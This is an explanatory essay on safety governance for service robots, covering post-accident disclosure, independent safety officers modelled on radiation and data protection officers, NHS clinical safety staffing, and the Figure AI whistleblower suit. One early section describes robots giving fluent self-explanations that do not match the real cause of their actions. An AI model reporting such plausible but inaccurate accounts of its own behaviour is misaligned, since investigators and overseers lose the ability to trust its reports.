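Lawyers may advise an owner to say as little as possible, since anything she discloses could help a claimant. But withholding too much is also risky. Both federal penalties against Cruise were for omissions from its reports, although companies whose omissions nobody discovers pay nothing. An owner can reduce the legal risk by separating facts from conclusions. For example, she can say within a day that the robot reversed into someone, and wait for the investigation before saying whose fault it was.

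### When a robot's stated reasons are not the causes

Some robots can fluently answer questions about their own behaviour. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, warn investigators not to accept such answers without checking them. If a neural network controls the robot, a separate program may produce the explanation after the action, and the explanation may not match the real cause. For example, a robot might report that it stopped for a pedestrian when its controller had reacted to a shadow. Judges who know little about AI may trust the answer too much, and the expert who could challenge it may work for the manufacturer.

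A robot's stated reasons might be only a plausible guess, so a good log is more useful than a good explanation. This also weakens level 4 of IEEE 7001, because the recorder might be storing such guesses. Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the recorded scene with one thing changed. If the software enters the crossing in 90 of 100 replays with an illuminated advertisement beside the light, but in only 4 of 100 without it, the advertisement very probably made the difference, whatever reason the robot gave.

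Such a test needs the software version that was running at the time. If the supplier has since updated the robot, investigators are testing only an approximation of the system that caused the accident, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* calls for better ways to express the uncertainty of the results. The owner should therefore have the supplier save a copy of the old version before installing a repair.

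Even a perfect replay would not show why the controller is sensitive to advertisements, and for some learned controllers nobody may be able to find out. The owner can still try to justify her decision to approve the crossing. She knew at the time that she was relying on software whose workings nobody could fully check, and she can explain what she did about it, such as testing the robots at night beside bright signs.

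## Independence, time and protection for the people who hold authority

A company can authorize its safety officer in writing to stop the robots, but give her only two hours a week for the job and a manager whose bonus shrinks each time she stops them. She will then hear of most problems late and hesitate to act on the rest.

| What she needs | What happens without it | What would show that she has it |
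|---|---|---|
| Competence | She cannot tell a routine stop from a failing sensor | Training on this robot at this site, and drills |
| Time | Nobody reads the near-miss reports | Protected hours in her contract |
| Budget | She has to ask the manager she is checking to pay for a test | A sum she can spend without asking |
| Access to the top | Managers soften her warnings on the way up | Regular meetings with the board or chief executive |
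| Freedom from conflicting targets | Every stop costs her money | Pay that does not depend on deliveries |
| Protection from dismissal | She keeps quiet | Only the board can remove her, with written reasons |

The outcome owner cannot have all six, because she runs the service. She will always have some kind of delivery target, and the company must be able to replace her if she runs the service badly. The safety officer can have all six because somebody else is responsible for deliveries. Independence is therefore mainly for the officer, but both need competence, time and money.

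### The US radiation safety officer

American hospitals that use radioactive materials on patients already have a post like this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in the NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, which lawyers cite as 10 CFR 35.24. The hospital's management appoints a radiation safety officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for implementing the radiation protection programme. The hospital must set out her authority, duties and responsibilities in writing. It must also give her "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to do four things:

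1. find weaknesses in the hospital's protection against radiation;
2. start, propose or supply remedies;
3. halt work that is unsafe;
4. check that the remedies are in place.

The last power, to verify, is easy to overlook. After the near miss on the Pittsburgh kerb ramp, Starship reported that it had corrected its map. An officer with this power could have gone to the crossing and watched where the robots waited.

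Written acceptance gives a candidate some bargaining power, since she can refuse to sign until she has the stop button and the hours. Ruth, the airport manager who had the title but no stop button, might have got one this way. But people who need a job may sign anyway, and after an accident the signature could help the employer blame the officer. The signature protects her better if the same document lists her powers.

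Management must still approve in writing every licence application, renewal and amendment before the hospital submits it. It must also approve each doctor, pharmacist or physicist before that person works with the materials in an authorised role, and any change to the programme that needs no licence amendment. The hospital itself, acting "through" the officer, must ensure that safety work follows the rules. The officer can pass tasks to an associate but cannot delegate her authority or her responsibility for the programme. In a robot service, the head of logistics would similarly approve who may run the robots, while the officer would check them and could stop them.

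The rule also lets a hospital use a temporary officer for up to 60 days a year when the usual officer is absent. The temporary officer must have the same qualifications and receive the same powers, and the hospital must notify the NRC. Hospitals with several of the more demanding kinds of use also need a safety committee, which must include a nursing representative and a manager who is neither the officer nor a user of the materials. A safety committee for robots based on this model would include a porter.

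The rule has gaps, though. The NRC sets no number of hours for "sufficient" time, which leaves the term open to interpretation. Section 35.24 also does not address dismissal, although a separate NRC rule forbids licence holders to punish employees for reporting safety violations. Having the post does not guarantee that it works, either. Between 2002 and 2008, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Philadelphia implanted radioactive seeds in 116 men with prostate cancer, and most of them received incorrect doses. The NRC fined the department $227,500 in 2010.

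That fine also shows that a robot deployer would lack outside enforcement if it simply copied the wording. The radiation safety officer is backed by a regulator that can inspect the hospital and penalise it. If a café or an airport promised its robot safety officer "sufficient" time, it alone would judge whether it had kept the promise.

### The EU data protection officer

Under the GDPR, an organisation with a data protection officer must involve her early in every matter concerning personal data, and give her resources, training and access to its data operations. It may not instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. But she only advises and monitors, so she cannot order anyone to switch off a robot's camera.

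| | Radiation safety officer | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|
| Written acceptance of the job | Required | Not required |
| Main work | Implements the safety programme | Advises, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator |
| Power to stop operations | Yes | No |
| Protection from dismissal | In a separate NRC rule | In the GDPR itself |
| Who answers for compliance | The hospital | The organisation |

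Because the organisation makes the decisions, it answers for them. If a shopping centre ignores its data protection officer's advice and lets its guide robots record every visitor, the regulator can fine the shopping centre, not the officer. Official EU guidance recommends that the organisation write down its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice. This record makes it harder for the organisation to claim later that it was not warned.

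Courts and regulators have ruled on how independent a data protection officer must be. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus 50,000 euros because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so was checking decisions they had helped to make. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a data protection officer may not also decide how the organisation uses personal data. A robot safety officer who also planned the robots' routes would have a similar conflict of interest.

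In 2022, the Court considered a German law that lets employers dismiss a data protection officer only for a serious reason, even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks. It accepted this protection, provided that employers can still remove an officer who is not qualified or does not do the work. Without that limit, a company could be unable to remove a safety officer who never reads the reports.

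A robot safety officer needs both the radiation officer's power to stop work and the data protection officer's safeguards against dismissal. Advice is often enough for privacy, because there is usually time to debate a camera before anyone installs it. But when a robot starts swinging its arm near patients, there is no time to consult the board, so the officer must be able to stop it herself. She is also more likely than an adviser to annoy people who earn money from the robots, so protection against dismissal matters more for her.

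### Clinical safety officers in England

Organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) have to fill a safety post, but nobody checks how much time comes with it. The clinical risks of health IT are covered by two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Clinicians serving as clinical safety officers oversee this work.

In early 2025, researchers sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England. Trusts run hospitals and other services, and the boards plan and pay for local care. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a technology counted as fully assured if it had two safety case reports, one for each clinical safety standard, partially assured if it had one, and not assured if it had neither. Youssof Oskrochi and Elliott Roy-Highley led the study,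 according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

Roy-Highley and colleagues returned to the data in *Unfit for the future?* (BMJ Innovations, 2026) and added staffing figures. By then, 211 organisations had replied. Of the 14,848 technologies in use, 70.1% had no documented assurance and 17% were fully assured, leaving about 13% with one of the two reports. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports a mean of 1.1 full-time clinical safety officer posts per organisation and a median of 1.0. Trusts averaged 1.3 posts and care boards 0.4.

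These figures probably overstate how much time NHS officers have. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* notes that only 163 organisations supplied data on hours, and that written comments suggested officers had less time than reported because they usually did the work on top of another job. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time they spent on the standards. In eleven, a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, held the role. A chief nurse has excellent access to the organisation's leadership but hardly any spare time, so an organisation can meet one condition for usable authority while failing to meet another.

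A rough calculation shows how thin the cover is. In the first study, 178 organisations reported 14,747 technologies, or about 83 each. If one full-time officer works 220 days a year, she has

220 / 83 ≈ 2.7 days

a year for each technology, including any new ones. That may be plenty for an appointment reminder, but not for a prescribing system, or for a robot that takes medicines to the wards. Most officers also have less time than this, since few of them do the job full time.

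The data do not prove that thin staffing caused the poor compliance, because the study captured one period and did not follow organisations as they hired or lost officers. A trust with careless leaders might neglect both the officer's post and the compliance paperwork, in which case hiring another officer would change little. Roy-Highley and colleagues identify three other causes: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective assurance processes. They think that these and thin staffing reinforce one another.

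In one comparison, more safety officers went with slightly less assurance. Trusts had about three times as many safety officers as care boards, but according to Digital Health, the median trust had fully assured only 24.5% of its technologies, slightly less than the 25.6% for all organisations. Trusts probably use more technologies, and more complicated ones, so the number of officers is hard to interpret without knowing their workload. A better test would compare similar trusts before and after some of them gave an officer more hours.

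The figures have other limits. A missing safety case does not show that a technology has harmed anyone. Thirty-seven organisations cited legal exemptions from answering at least part of the request, most often because finding the information would take too long. Some said they had no central register of their technologies. The study left out general practice and adult social care. Oskrochi and Roy-Highley work for digital health companies, so they may have an interest in the more professional safety workforce they recommend, but the counts came from the NHS organisations.

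NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) reports on 11 focus groups held between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they consistently found the current ways of ensuring compliance insufficient. They also asked for stricter requirements where the risk is high and more flexibility elsewhere, which could let a clinical safety officer spend less time on software such as appointment reminders and more on robots.

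The review is more positive about the workforce than Roy-Highley and colleagues are, crediting the standards with a mature safety system and thousands of trained officers. Both descriptions can be true, because a trust may have six trained clinicians who each spend an hour a week on the work. The legal duty is also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. Parliament has changed the law so that organisations must comply with information standards, but NHS England explains that they still only have to "have regard to" the current versions of these two. Revised versions will probably carry the stronger duty. NHS England has promised to report on the consultation and propose how to revise the standards.

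The two standards cover health IT systems, so they may not apply to many service robots, such as those that only carry linen. The study is still relevant to a hospital that plans to appoint a robot safety officer. The hospital should estimate how many hours the work will take before it fills the post. For a fleet of twelve robots, the officer might need four hours a month to read complaints and near-miss reports, six to walk the routes, five to review changes, three for a pause drill, and four to check that repairs have worked. That makes 22 hours, or about three working days. If the hospital gives her only an afternoon a month, it is accepting in advance that most of this work will not get done.

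### The Figure AI lawsuit

Time and access to senior executives do not help an officer who expects to lose her job for using them. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that builds humanoid robots and hopes to put them into homes and workplaces. On 21 November 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

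Gruendel alleges that he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also claims that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He says Figure showed investors a safety plan and then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed.

*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, describes an allegation that the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain when it was put through impact tests. Gruendel also says the company dropped work on certifying the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. He received a raise and a good performance review on 29 July 2025, and Figure fired him on 2 September, citing a "change in business direction".

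Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. The suit was still pending in late March 2026, according to Particle News' *melania trump debuts figure ai humanoid at white house education summit* and AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*. The allegations concern robots still in development and describe danger to employees, not to customers or passers-by, so they do not show how often robots in service hurt people.

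The case is still useful for designing a safety post, whichever side is right. If Gruendel's account is true, he had expertise and direct access to the chief executive, but the people he criticised could end his employment. If Figure's account is true, the company had a legitimate reason to remove him and now has to defend itself against suspicion of retaliation. A rule that only the board may dismiss the head of safety, after hearing from that person and recording its reasons, would have helped whichever side is telling the truth.

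Dismissal can cut off a person's access to an organization's leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on a chatbot, not on robots. He alleges that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders.

Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected complaints, although the employer can rebut the presumption. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of EU law in fields including product safety and privacy. If an employer dismisses someone who made such a report, it must prove that it had another reason. These laws may not protect people who complain about rights outcomes. For example, a safety officer who complains that robots keep blocking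 kerb ramps may not be reporting a breach of any law they cover.

Legal protections also work slowly. A court may award an officer lost wages two years after her dismissal, but in the meantime the robots keep running, and her successor may be afraid to raise concerns after seeing her dismissed. A deployer that wants honest warnings therefore also needs its own safeguards. For example, it could keep any stop she ordered in force until the board has reviewed her dismissal, so that nobody can get the robots restarted quickly by firing her.

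### Responsible-AI staff

Most people who lack power in a safety role never sue. Several interview studies describe their everyday work at technology companies, where "responsible AI" staff try to prevent harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) found that much of this work began only after outside pressure, for example from the press.

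*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) describes three obstacles to ethics work in companies. Companies organise their work around product launches, so an ethical concern looks like a delay. They reward what they can measure, and ethics is hard to measure. They also reorganise teams so often that staff lose the contacts and knowledge they depend on. As a result, employees, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took considerable personal risks when they raised concerns.

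The third obstacle, reassignment or reorganisation, gets less attention than dismissal but may be more common. Instead of firing a safety officer it finds troublesome, a robot company can move her to another division or merge her team into the delivery department. A rule against dismissal alone would not prevent this. The GDPR's wording is better because it also forbids penalising data protection officers for doing their jobs.

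For *It's about Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work. Although the participants were software engineers, who are well paid and hard to replace, even they often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. They were held back by insecure jobs or immigration status and by their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise ethical problems is not enough if they cannot act on them.

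Interviews like these cannot show how common the obstacles are, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to talk to researchers. The studies also leave out the managers, who might reply that some of the concerns were weak, or that the company considered them and reasonably decided otherwise. But the obstacles are plausible for robots too. A deployer may have promised a city 50 robots by June, and it can count deliveries much more easily than it can count the people who now avoid the pavement because of them.

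### Whether independence lets managers off

Line managers make the serious complaint that having an independent safety officer can make everyone else less careful. The head of operations may stop looking for dangers herself and assume that anything the officer has not stopped is safe. After an accident, she can say that safety was the officer's responsibility.

Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Adding guards can reduce security if each of them relies on the others to stay alert. The effect is easy to calculate for two people. If the manager notices a share *m* of the dangers and the officer independently notices a share *s*, the share that both of them miss is

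(1 − m) × (1 − s)

Suppose the manager on her own notices 90% of dangers, so 10% get through, and the company then appoints an officer who notices 60%.

| Dangers the manager notices once there is an officer | Dangers both miss |
|---|---|
| 90% (she is as careful as before) | 4% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 60% | 16% |

The officer makes the service safer if the manager still notices more than 75% of the dangers, and less safe if she notices fewer. These figures are invented, and the real result could be worse, because two people who read the same reports tend to miss the same things. It could also be better, because a manager who knows that someone will check may be more careful. Neither effect seems to have been measured in robot services.

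The objection is strongest against an officer who takes over the manager's checks or signs her approvals, and much weaker against one who can only advise her or stop the work. The manager still has to decide whether the route is safe, and she can't treat the officer's silence as approval. Both legal models divide responsibility this way. Under the radiation rule, management signs the important approvals, and under the GDPR, the organisation is responsible for what it does with the officer's advice.

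A robot deployer can use simple measures to reinforce the head of operations' own responsibility for safety. She could write her assessment of a new route before she reads the officer's, so that she cannot simply adopt it. The officer could inspect a few routes chosen at random instead of all of them, which leaves the routine checks with the people who run the service. The company could also judge the head of operations partly on how many of the dangers the officer found she had already listed.

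Small deployers face the objection in another form, because a café with one robot will never employ a safety officer. It could hire a consultant for a day every few months, or share one with other cafés, as EU law allows related companies to share a data protection officer. A consultant is more independent than an employee in some ways, but one who wants the next contract also has a reason to be agreeable. HSJ's *The NHS's digital accountability gap* (2026) argues that outsourcing can expand the NHS's capacity for safety checks but cannot absorb the clinical risk or the state's ultimate responsibility. A café owner who hires a consultant likewise remains responsible. The consultant can tell the owner that the robot turns too sharply beside the children's table, and can have the right to switch it off that afternoon, but the owner still decides whether it serves lunch there the next day.
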